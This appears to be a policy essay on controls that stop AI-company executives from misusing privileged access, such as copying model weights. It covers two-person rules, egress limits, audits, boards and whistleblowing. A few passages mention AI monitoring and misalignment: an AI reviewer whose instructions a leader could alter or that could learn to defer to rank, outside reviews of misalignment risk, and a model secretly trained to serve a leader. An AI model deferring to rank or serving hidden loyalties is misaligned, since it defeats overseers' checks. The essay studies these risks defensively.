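Experiments in hospitals suggest that 40% isn't absurd. In the best known, which the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published in 1966, a researcher phoned 22 nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith, whom none of them had met. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

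The hospital's rules forbade staff to give medication on telephone orders. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 21 of the 22 nurses still set out to give the drug, actually a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. About half of the 21 later said they hadn't noticed the overdose. The others had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

Some of the nurses who complied had failed to check, and others had trusted an expert, so not all of them were suppressing doubts out of fear. An approver at an AI developer could make the same mistakes if a request from a famous research lead looked routine. Telling approvers to be brave wouldn't help much if the approval form didn't show what was unusual about the request.

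The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people with nothing at stake, so the comparison is weak. But a developer shouldn't be very reassured if its security staff say in a survey that they would refuse the founder.

A follow-up in 1977 found much less obedience. Rank and Jacobson phoned 18 nurses, using the name of a doctor they knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to consult colleagues, and only two prepared to give the dose. JoVE's *Obedience* attributes the difference to the nurses' chance to discuss the order, but the follow-up also changed the drug and the caller, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

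A 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues more closely matches the problem of rank. An actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams during simulated emergencies involving children. Simply Psychology reports that 24 teams followed the order, and that teams were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically. The teams may have been less careful in a simulation than they would be with a real child.

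Laboratory research on obedience gives a similarly middling figure. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, experimenters told people to give another participant what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment involving 740 people and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

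This willingness to obey hasn't disappeared since the 1960s. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 of 40 participants in one condition pressed every switch. The last switch was marked 150 volts, though, compared with 450 in Milgram's original experiment.

Across the hospital studies, the share of staff who followed a bad order ranged from 11% to 95%. A developer can't apply these figures to its own staff, but it can try to recreate the conditions of the 1977 study. Approvers should be able to confirm who is asking, know what a normal request looks like, and discuss a doubtful one with someone outside the requester's chain of command. Discussion might make approvers' decisions more alike, but that is a problem only if it makes them more likely to approve the same bad request.

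The developer could also measure how often its staff defer to the founder. With his agreement, an outside team could send improper requests in his name and record how many are granted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends giving the most demanding security testers an insider's login. Letting testers use the founder's authority would extend that idea to senior insiders. Some of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security tests, but that isn't a good reason to skip this test.

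### What airlines learned about captains

Airlines have tried to reduce the authority gradient by training crews. In March 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance, while a Pan Am plane was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane had left the runway. The captain, one of KLM's most senior instructors, emphatically said it had, and nobody challenged him again. The collision killed 583 people. Dutch investigators put more weight on confusing radio messages, so the captain's rank was probably only part of the cause.

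Over the following years, airlines introduced what is now called crew resource management. It teaches captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to state a concern clearly, then repeat it more forcefully if the captain ignores them.

In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them. Captains and first officers usually share the flying fairly evenly, so about half would be expected. First officers may have been slower to correct captains than captains were to correct first officers. But captains may also have taken the controls more often in difficult conditions.

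There is little evidence that the training prevents accidents. In 2006, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the courses improved safety. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft and warning systems explain some of that.

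Training staff to challenge their superiors would probably help an AI developer less than it helps an airline. A first officer who stays silent may die in the crash, and the captain usually can't dismiss her. A head of infrastructure who refuses the founder could lose his job, while agreeing will usually have no visible consequence. Training could usefully supplement an independent approver, but it is a weak substitute for one.

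### The nuclear two-person rule

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter than most two-party authorisation. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

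There is no known case of an unauthorised nuclear launch. This record is encouraging, but few people have probably tried, and secrecy, screening and coded locks also contributed to it. The wider system of checks has failed at least once. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

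The rule also doesn't restrain the person at the top. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The officers below can check that the order came from the president, but the procedure doesn't include judging whether it is wise. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

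Under two-party authorisation, if the founder of an AI developer asks for a copy of the weights, the two approvers may check only that he really sent the request. That check would stop an impostor but not an unwise request from the founder himself. To prevent that, the company's rules would have to tell approvers to judge the reason for the request and protect them if they refuse.

### Limits on outgoing data

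A limit on how much data can leave the weight store doesn't depend on anyone saying no at the time. If only 10 gigabytes a day could leave without special permission, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days instead of a couple of days, giving the security team much longer to notice the theft.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had installed preliminary limits on how much data could leave its systems. It hoped eventually to lower them until even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, the company also had to learn how data normally left its systems. It thought it might one day need to keep weights on a network with no outside connection. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its research network could send data only to approved destinations.

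A leader can weaken this control by having someone raise the limit. A developer can't simply forbid increases, because they are sometimes needed, for example to send a new model to a cloud partner before launch. But it could delay every increase by two days, as with the time lock, and have each request trigger an immediate notice to someone outside the chief executive's control. Reductions could still take effect at once. A founder who wanted a copy for a meeting the next morning would have to wait, and so would anyone threatening him to get one.

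The limits do little for research secrets, which can fit in an ordinary email.

### Hardware that will not release the weights

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure by running the model in an isolated area that the rest of the machine can't read, even if an administrator instructs it to. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which software is running there, and a separate system releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list.

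This is mainly a defence against administrators and staff at cloud companies. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for such protection on AI chips, that Anthropic has co-written a paper on it, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. OpenAI is working on it with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. This is evidence of interest more than of finished protection. Most of the work protects models while they are being run rather than trained, so a research lead might still have ordinary access to an unfinished model.

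A stronger design, the secure weight module, would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device. The device would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no command for releasing the weights, so an engineer would be unable to extract them even if the chief executive ordered it.

Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that the tamper-resistant casing alone would take 18 months to four years to develop. The module would also leave some ways to copy a model. The weights exist elsewhere before anyone loads them into it, and an outsider with enough of a model's answers could train a rough imitation.

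Even very good hardware depends on the people who decide which software is approved and who holds the keys, and a leader who controls those people may be able to get around it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force set the codes on the missiles' locks to eight zeros, because commanders worried more about delay than about unauthorised use. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable the missiles. If Blair was right, the organisation that ran the locks had made them nearly useless.

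A developer could reduce this danger by dividing control of the keys. Suppose there are five key holders, any four can approve a change, and only three report to the chief executive. Every change would then need approval from at least one of the other two, but work could continue if one of them were unavailable.

### Logs that administrators cannot alter

A log can make it hard to hide the copying of weights, though it doesn't prevent it. An ordinary log offers little protection against the administrator who runs it, because he may be able to delete incriminating entries. To guard against this, a system can immediately send each entry to a second store that the administrator doesn't control. It can also give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint.

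Someone who controlled the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints. A developer can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. The fingerprint is small and reveals nothing about the company's work, but anyone can later use it to check whether the history has changed.

Anthropic reports that it collects security logs centrally, analyses them automatically and sends alerts about suspicious activity, but its administrators may still be able to alter the logs. The company also uses decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. A decoy works as well against a senior thief as against a junior one, provided the senior thief doesn't know where it is and doesn't receive the alert.

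Rank affects what people do with a log more than it affects the log itself. Peter Williams could read his employer's network logs and oversaw the investigator, so an unalterable log wouldn't have been enough. A log may also record only the subordinate who carried out an order. A form that requires the name of whoever wanted the access would be a simple fix. A subordinate could leave out a founder's name, but she would have to make a false statement to protect him, which many people would hesitate to do.

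### What the NSA managed after Snowden

After Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's rights, leaked classified documents to journalists in 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried several of these controls at once. Its director, Keith Alexander, said that summer that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule and cut the number of its system administrators by about 90%. The agency drew up 40 security measures.

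In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of the seven measures it considered most important for privileged access. It estimated that the contractor had taken about 1.5 million documents.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partly in place; unlocked equipment at three of the four sites visited |
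| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place; missing for some high-risk users |
| Monitoring of privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | No effective reduction |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | No effective reduction |

The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went wrong. The agency hadn't known how many it had before the leak, and its first count came from a spreadsheet it no longer had. It removed privileged access from some users and made them reapply, then treated the resulting total as a reduction when it should have used it as the baseline for one. The number of privileged users rose afterwards.

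In June 2015, the NSA told congressional committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors found that some of those were only partly in place. The agency accepted the recommendations but called its rapid progress "a good news story". It said it had made the changes while running a huge network, and that no measure could remove the danger entirely. Government Executive (2017) notes that the auditors acknowledged improvements.

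Two-person access took even longer. In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general listed it among plans the agency still hadn't carried out, according to The Daily Beast. A year later, six years after the leak, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was still criticising data centres and equipment rooms for lacking proper two-person controls.

The audits tested whether the controls were in place, so they don't show how many thefts the controls prevented. Discouragingly, another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, kept taking classified material home for three years after the Snowden leak. By the time the FBI arrested him in August 2016, he had been doing so for about two decades.

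Snowden and Martin weren't senior, and the audits didn't examine whether the NSA's leaders obeyed the new rules, so the case is more useful as a warning that announced controls may not be in place. The agency had a large budget, an urgent reason to act and Congress watching, yet it took years to put a two-person rule on its doors. A developer's statement that it uses two-party authorisation is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked how often the rule applies and who is exempt.

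### Slower work, habit and emergencies

Gardner and colleagues include strict controls on privileged users and separation of duties among their 22 recommended practices, but both take up staff time. If a developer handles 200 access requests a day and each takes an approver three minutes, approvals take ten hours of work a day. The people waiting also lose time, and at a company rushing to launch a model they will press for exceptions. It is better to reduce the number of tasks that need raw access to weights than to speed up approvals.

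When approvals are fast, approving can become a habit. Suppose an approver handles 20 requests a day and one in 2,000 is improper. She will see an improper one about every 100 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 proper ones. She is unlikely to read them all carefully.

A complete set of approvals may show that people filled in the forms, but not that they checked anything. Nurses face the same difficulty when they check doctors' orders. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses described checking orders in pairs but sometimes falling back on routine when the ward was busy. They also kept records partly to protect themselves, and tended to conceal errors. Sending each approver an occasional fake request would give them a reason to keep reading the requests and show the company which approvers had stopped reading them.

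AI could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it might be less deferential than a subordinate because it has no salary to lose. But a leader may be able to have its instructions changed, as someone did with Grok's, and it could also learn to trust requests from senior people. It would need the same test with fake requests as human approvers.

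Emergencies are the hardest case, because waiting for approval can sometimes do more harm than skipping it. Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes a case in which urgency weakened both the human and the technical checks. A doctor ordered a drug aloud because typing the order seemed too slow. A nurse suspected that the dose was too high but was reluctant to say so in front of others, and someone overrode a safety feature of the machine that dispensed the drug.

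AI developers also need a way to act quickly, for instance if an intruder is inside the network and the second approver is asleep. An emergency procedure could let one person act alone, but alert an outsider immediately, expire within hours and require a review the next day. The company would have to list in advance what counts as an emergency, because a founder in a hurry will tend to treat any urgent task as one. An intrusion or a major outage might qualify, but a demonstration for an important partner wouldn't.

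Developers should also publish how many exceptions they allow to their controls. In May 2025, Anthropic candidly said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", a problem most large organisations probably share. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or who held them. Ten exceptions would be a minor concern if they were for maintenance software, but if executives held them, the controls wouldn't apply to the people best able to misuse their access.

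## Can boards, auditors and regulators check the executives?

An executive who holds an exception will probably keep it until someone with the authority to remove it finds out. That could be a head of security, an auditor, a director or a government inspector. Whether they act depends partly on who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them, and on what they can see without asking.

Company directors can usually demand any document, but only if they know it exists. OpenAI's directors could have asked about Bing's test in India at any time, yet they reportedly learned of it from an employee in a hallway.

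### A security chief who works for the founder

Suppose the head of security, whose team runs the monitoring, notices that the founder still keeps research documents on a personal laptop under an exception that expired in March. She is badly placed to do anything about it, because the founder appointed her, sets her bonus and can dismiss her. She may also have approved the exception herself.

A developer could strengthen its security chief's position without taking her out of management. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says a bank's board should approve the appointment or dismissal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank should announce a dismissal. Under a similar rule, a founder could still dismiss an awkward security chief, but he would have to persuade the directors first, and outsiders would find out.

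She would also need to meet regularly with directors without any other executives present. If she met them only when something was wrong, asking for a meeting would amount to an accusation, and she might put it off.

These changes would make it safer for her to speak, but she would still be judging controls she had designed. Many companies therefore have a separate team to test them.

### Internal auditors

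Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work, and their head reports to the board. Listed companies and banks commonly have an internal audit team, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could set one up. AI developers already commission outside tests of particular models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks.

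The researchers propose audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. A governance audit would examine who can approve a release, how warnings reach the board and how the company controls overrides. The researchers consider this the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit, because auditors mainly read documents and interview people.

In the founder's case, auditors could list every exception in force, find out who wanted each one and compare the list with the access logs. They could then ask the approvers what they had known and whether they had felt able to refuse. The auditors' report would go to the board without the founder editing it.

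Auditors need the logs and interviews because they can't tell from written policies alone whether anyone follows them. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a known flaw that it hadn't fixed. Gomez and colleagues point out that Equifax had documented policies for handling such risks.

Auditors also add to the number of people with sensitive access, which is a serious objection to letting them handle model weights or training methods. But they don't need access to either to check a founder's exceptions.

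Timing is a harder problem for internal audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. They suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, after events such as a deployment without the required safety approvals. Even a rapid review is far too slow to stop a founder from copying the weights the next day, so internal audit is better suited to finding a pattern of exceptions than to preventing any one of them.

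Nobody has yet tested the proposal at an AI developer, but internal auditors did expose an executive at the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, found that the company had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. She reported mainly to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks. He later pleaded guilty to fraud.

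Cooper's ability to report to the board probably mattered a lot, since her boss was running the fraud. Her team also worked for WorldCom full time and knew its books, whereas Enron had handed much of its internal audit to its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. They also recommend that staff wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

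### Lower losses where controls exist

The ACFE's fraud figures seem to show that controls like these work very well. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* lists the five controls associated with the largest reductions in median loss in the 2026 study.

| Control | Reduction in median loss |
|---|---|
| Management review | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 53% |
| Code of conduct | 50% |
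| Surprise audits | 50% |
| Job rotation and compulsory leave | 49% |

ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses. Better-run companies may have both more controls and lower losses. The reductions also add up to 257%, so they can't all be separate effects.

A control can also lower the median loss without preventing any fraud. Suppose a group of companies discovers five frauds, of $60,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000. The median is $200,000. If surprise audits then uncover two more frauds, of $10,000 and $20,000, the median falls to $100,000. Finding small frauds early is useful, but here the median has halved even though the companies have lost just as much money as before.

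The figures also combine frauds by people of every rank, so they don't show how well the controls work on executives. Management review, which has the largest figure, is probably the least useful for checking executives, because a chief executive has no manager and only the board can review his decisions.

Compulsory leave is more promising, because a stand-in may notice what the absent person was hiding. The ACFE lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign, and the median loss in cases with that sign was $250,000, compared with about $104,000 across all cases. This link is also only a correlation. The Indonesian road experiment is better evidence that checks on leaders reduce losses, because the villages that faced an audit were chosen at random.

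### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors voted to remove Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people who didn't work there, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in a statement, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job.

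By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and the number of signatories soon passed 700. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, had offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

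Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

The directors lost the support of the people who had given them evidence. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, and that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati. Both later signed the staff letter.

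The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not warned important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond.

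Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. They therefore weren't neutral about how the crisis had ended, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders couldn't assess the evidence.

The formal power to dismiss had some value, since the directors did remove Altman and nobody showed that they lacked the authority. They lost because they needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep cooperating, and neither had to support them. If the directors had shared their evidence, they might have kept more of the staff's support, although the share sale would still have given employees a strong reason to want Altman back.

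Boards may do better with smaller powers, such as delaying a launch for a month or cancelling an exception granted to an executive. These give staff much less reason to revolt than dismissing a popular leader does. Zico Kolter's committee twice asked OpenAI to delay models and, by his account, met no pushback.

### Who can overrule the board now?

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the change took effect, the two boards had the same members, including Altman, except that Kolter sat only on the foundation's board. The foundation's directors would therefore mostly have been supervising themselves.

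Anthropic separates the two roles more clearly. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and its arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who joins, but less than a chief executive has over a security chief.

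*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's board had seven seats in October 2026. The trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, so it had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The other three included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors could lose a close vote because of the vacancy. Directors would normally expect him to stand aside from a vote on his own job, but not from one on whether to release a model.

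Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent, and describes this as a failsafe that protects shareholders. The full trust agreement isn't public, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI's crisis as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match the formal arrangements.

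Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could change the balance again. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), a single special share would give the seven cofounders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board.

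This would make it hard for public investors to force Anthropic to cut safety spending for profit, but it would do less to protect the company from its founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, they could get their way by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did to get their chief executive back.

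### Signatures and clawbacks

Selling shares to the US public would also give Anthropic's top executives new personal duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires the chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report, stating that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood. They must also state that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses, and have told its auditors and audit committee about any fraud involving managers. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison.

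The signature should make it harder for a leader to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove what the leader knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to accounting fraud, and prosecutors relied on their testimony against him. Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

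US law also allows clawback, the recovery of pay that an executive has already received. If misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover up to a year of the chief executive's bonuses and profits from selling shares. Since late 2023, listed companies have also had to recover bonuses that were based on mistaken figures, regardless of fault. If an executive received $3 million for hitting a profit target, but would have received only $1 million under the corrected figures, the company must recover $2 million.

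Both clawback rules depend on a correction to the accounts, so they would rarely cover the harms that matter most at an AI developer. Copying model weights or cutting a safety test doesn't change last year's profits. Clawback also works poorly against founders, because most of their wealth is usually in shares they have held for years, not in bonuses.

Certification would be easier to adapt. A chief executive could sign a quarterly statement for the board listing his access, every exception he asked for and every safety recommendation he rejected. This would take little time, and a false entry would be easier to prove than a general failure of leadership. Someone would still have to compare the statement with the logs, as auditors compare a company's accounts with its records.

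### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers' jobs don't depend on the chief executive, but their access may. The nonprofit METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In May, it found that part of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the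 public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The verdict is fairly tough, and it relied partly on material the public couldn't see. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters because the public will never see a review that a company blocks.

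METR's position has since improved in some ways. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. METR published its first findings on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Under the new terms, METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

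In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

Such judgements affect whether an outside review happens at all. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the public report omits important evidence and the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The trust provides some protection, because it can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewer.

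*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close socially to the people it reviews, and powerless if Anthropic withdraws its access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Payment seems less of a problem, since METR evaluated one of Anthropic's models in September under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). However, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

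Anthropic's policy addresses reviewers' closest ties to the company by barring anyone who has a financial interest in it or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Access is the more serious weakness, because the company can end it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove those supervisors.

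### What the law requires

Regulators' powers are harder for a company to revoke. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues note that the two laws have nearly identical wording. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

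California requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside and outside the company. Its incident-reporting rule is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a founder gave a copy of the weights to a business partner and nobody got hurt, the company probably wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

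The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, as an incident that developers must report within five days, whether or not it injures anyone. Companies that sign the code must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Gomez and colleagues add that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether these processes work, and report the results to the board or a similar body.

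In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, as listed companies do, the auditors will have a reason to keep them happy. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Congress later banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. AI audits will probably need similar rules.

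Laws that hold a company to its own framework also give it a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has a separate legal framework, which is narrower than its main one.

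Regulators could learn more from the confidential reports that Delaney and colleagues propose. These would cover the number of people with each kind of access, every breach of security rules, malicious or not, and the number of people the company had flagged as a possible risk. The researchers treat a low number of flagged people as reassuring, but it could also mean that nobody dares to flag the founder. Figures for each rank and a count of the exceptions that executives hold would help. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would be useful only if regulators had the expertise to assess them.

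### Executives' own access and exceptions

None of these outside checks mainly concerns what executives themselves can reach, but some could be extended to cover it.

| Outside check | Main subject | Would it reveal an executive's exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Risks from AI models | Probably not |
| California and New York laws | Published frameworks and serious incidents | Only if the framework covers them or a reportable incident follows |
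| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large developers' safety practices | Possibly, if the auditors test who can skip a rule |
| EU code of practice | Severe risks, including insider threats | Possibly, if officials ask |
| Delaney and colleagues' proposal | Access, monitoring and security breaches | Only partly, since it doesn't ask who can order an exception |

METR has concentrated on AI systems rather than staff. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. That risk is relevant to the worry that a leader might have a model trained to serve them secretly.

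The embedded METR team might be able to look more widely, because Amodei said such evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. But employee-level access may not show them much about the founder, since an ordinary employee couldn't read a message from him asking the head of infrastructure for a copy of the weights.

Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, developers should restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using internal models. This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company does plan to log all its critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. This would be a check on the CEO only if the alerts went to someone he couldn't dismiss.

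A developer could considerably improve its board's oversight of executives by adding one sentence to its published framework, promising the board a quarterly list of every exception that an executive holds or has requested. California and New York require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking that promise could break the law. Illinois's auditors might also check whether the developer keeps it. But none of the three states specifically requires the promise, and the executives it would bind usually propose or approve the framework's contents.

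## Can staff safely report someone who outranks them?

A leader who controls the alerts, the logs and the list of exceptions usually still needs other people's help. If a founder asks the head of infrastructure to copy the model weights and the head of security approves the copy, both of them know who asked for it. If either tells someone with the power to act, the company can find out even if every automated alert goes to the founder's subordinates.

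### Tips find more fraud than audits do

Tips uncovered 43% of the cases in the 2026 fraud study, according to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*. Internal audits uncovered 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees sent more than half of the tips, so they exposed more than a fifth of all the frauds in the study.

These figures cover fraudsters of every rank. Tips may matter more when the suspect is a leader, because other ways of detecting fraud get weaker. A leader can redirect an alert or, as WorldCom's finance chief did, try to postpone an audit, but colleagues can still report what they remember. They may be more reluctant to report a leader, however, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

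Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to find a fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without one. The channel may not account for all of this difference, because organisations that have one also tend to be larger. Brady Ware notes that 85% of larger organisations have a channel, compared with only 24% of those with fewer than 100 staff.

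### How often do reporters suffer for it?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of frauds at large US companies, reports that in 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. But names tend to become public only in serious disputes, so this figure would leave out employees who reported a fraud quietly and kept their jobs.

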